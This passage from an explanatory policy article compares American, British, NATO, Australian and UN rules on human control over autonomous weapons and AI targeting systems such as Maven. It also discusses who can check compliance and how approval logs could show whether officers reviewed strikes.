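The bill's definition of the accountable commander also needs work. It means the highest-ranking officer with command authority over the weapon, who might be a general in charge of a whole theatre of war. A general who had to judge 1,000 strikes in 24 hours, without a break, would have about 86 seconds for each. The bill avoids this problem by allowing accountability for a "class" of attacks, but then one signature might cover hundreds of targets. It would be better to name the officer who approved the strike and the superior who set the conditions.

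The bill also defines autonomous weapons more broadly than the directive does. The directive covers weapons that can select *and* engage targets by themselves, while the bill covers those that can identify, select *or* engage them. Read literally, the bill's definition could include an ordinary homing missile, because it engages its target without further help after launch. Yet the bill's main rules apply only to weapon systems that use AI to recommend or engage targets. Maven might fall outside those rules for the same reason it falls outside the directive.

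None of this was law in early December. Schiff's bill went to the Armed Services Committee on 8 June and remains a proposal. On 8 December, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the text of a compromise defence bill, based on its own version and the one the House had passed in July. Both chambers still had to vote on it, and the president had to sign it.

The committee's rules will become law only if they are in that final text. The contents list of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) has a part on research, which includes sections on autonomy requirements for uncrewed ships and a pilot programme for securing AI data. That part has no general section on autonomous weapons, but the House subcommittee had put its AI proposals in the part on cyberspace, so the omission doesn't mean that negotiators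 dropped the Senate's rules. According to the Senate Armed Services Committee's summary of its June draft, the bill would also permit the new combatant command for robotic and autonomous systems.

A law would stay in force after a change of defense secretary and give Congress firmer grounds to demand evidence, but a directive is easier to correct when technology changes or a rule works badly. Congress could get much of both benefits by writing lasting duties into law, such as keeping records and naming who approved a strike, and leaving technical test standards to the Pentagon. Horowitz, who is relaxed about the directive, told NOTUS that a law putting humans at the centre of decisions to use force would make a difference.

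### British, NATO and Australian standards

America's allies have similar standards and don't generally promise human approval of every strike either. In 2022, Britain said that weapons which identify, select and attack targets must have "context-appropriate human involvement". This can mean live supervision or setting the limits within which a weapon operates. Britain also said it did not intend to develop weapons without such involvement, which it calls fully autonomous. Britain might therefore accept a weapon that the Pentagon calls autonomous if people had set its limits carefully enough.

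British rules cover software that isn't a weapon more clearly than American rules do. A 2024 Ministry of Defence directive, JSP 936, sets rules for developing and using AI across British defence, including for decision support. It binds the ministry's staff but doesn't set a minimum time or amount of evidence for approving a target.

NATO adopted six principles for using AI in 2021, covering lawfulness, responsibility, explainability, reliability, the ability to control a system, and bias. They apply to all military AI, including the version of Maven that NATO bought in 2025. The principles are political commitments between governments, so NATO can encourage members to follow them and set conditions for its own systems, but it can't punish a member that approves targets carelessly.

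In 2019, Australia told the United Nations that it used a "system of control", in which people are supposed to exercise control throughout a weapon's life, from its design and legal review to the orders for its use in battle. This approach makes sense for a missile, but it helps less when the important judgment comes in the last 90 seconds, as it does for The Cove's commander considering an ally's AI recommendation.

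Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires member states, including Australia and Britain, to check whether a new weapon, or a new means or method of warfare, would be unlawful. The United States is not bound by the protocol but reviews its weapons under its own policy. Governments still have to decide whether targeting software is a "means or method of warfare", and they seldom publish their reviews.

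These differences matter when allies share targets. An American system might recommend a target to an Australian commander whose legal duties are stricter. Even if the recommendation meets American policy, the commander still has a duty to check it.

### The UN talks and meaningful human control

Many countries want a stricter standard than "appropriate" judgment. In September 2025, 42 states issued a joint statement at UN talks in Geneva supporting meaningful human control and saying that the draft text was ready to serve as a basis for negotiations. Under most definitions, meaningful human control requires people to understand the weapon, predict its effects and govern each use of force. Supporters disagree about whether setting tight limits beforehand is enough. But the emphasis is on the control people actually have, while the American standard is about whether designers have allowed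 for it.

The talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. Decisions need consensus, so Russia, the United States or any other member can block a new treaty. Even if the negotiators succeed, their focus on autonomous weapons would leave decision-support systems such as Maven or Lavender mostly uncovered.

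A 2023 UN policy paper called for a legally binding agreement by 2026 to prohibit weapons that operate without human control. Just Security attributes much of the slow progress to disagreement over definitions. The United States, Britain, Australia and four other countries proposed draft rules in 2023 that mostly restated how existing law applies to autonomous weapons. Other states want new prohibitions, including on weapons that target people. In November 2025, 156 countries voted in a UN General Assembly committee for a resolution urging progress towards an agreement. Five countries voted against it, including the United States and Russia.

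The negotiating group had until the convention's review conference in November 2026 to finish its work. As of December, no treaty specifically on autonomous weapons was in force. An agreed text would bind only the states that ratified it, and those most likely to ratify soon are not necessarily those building the most advanced weapons. A treaty without the major military powers could still influence them, as the ban on anti-personnel mines has influenced some countries that never joined. But compliance might be harder to check than it is for mines, which inspectors can find and count, because the same drone could be lawful or forbidden depending on a software setting.

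### The US-Chinese statement on nuclear weapons

In Lima on 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the first time the leaders of the United States and China had said this together.

The statement isn't a treaty and doesn't provide for inspections. It applies only to the decision itself, so China could use AI to warn its leaders of an attack, and the United States could use it to plan a response, without contradicting the statement. In 2022, the United States, Britain and France made a broader commitment to keep people involved in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear weapons. The word "informing" matters because a leader who has the final say can still start a war based on a false warning.

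The Lima statement is still useful. Neither government has much reason to want a machine to start a nuclear war, so each has an interest in keeping its word even if nobody verifies compliance. The statement also gives officials an agreed starting point for talks on warning systems, where the incentives are more complicated and a mistake could be just as dangerous.

### Who can check compliance?

| Rule | Is it binding? | Whom does it cover? | Who can check? |
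|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Yes, as an internal order, which the Pentagon can change | US Defense Department | Pentagon officials; Congress, through reports |
| US targeting doctrine | It guides commanders but isn't a law | US forces | Commanders and Pentagon officials |
| Senate committee's rules | Only if Congress enacts them | US Defense Department | Congress and the Pentagon's testers |
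| HALO Act | No, it is a proposal | US Defense Department | Congress and investigators, using its records |
| British policy and JSP 936 | JSP 936 binds ministry staff | British defence | The ministry; Parliament, to a limited extent |
| NATO principles | Politically, not legally | NATO and its members | Mostly each member |
| Australian system of control | The treaty duty to review weapons is binding; the wider approach is policy | Australian forces | The Australian government |
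| 42-state statement | No | The states that signed it | Nobody formally |
| US-Chinese nuclear statement | Politically, not legally | The two governments | Neither can reliably check the other |

The existing law of armed conflict binds all these countries' forces in war, but it doesn't provide routine inspections of their targeting software.

Kendall's example of the hidden switch suggests that foreign inspectors would learn little about human approval by examining a drone. Domestic checks are more promising because investigators can compare the rules with what officers did.

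A useful log would record when the recommendation appeared, when the officer opened the evidence and when they approved the strike. It could show that 500 approvals took three seconds each, or that nobody had opened the photographs, though it couldn't prove that the officer thought carefully. If the software kept these times during the Iran campaign, Congress could ask for such figures now, without a new directive or treaty.
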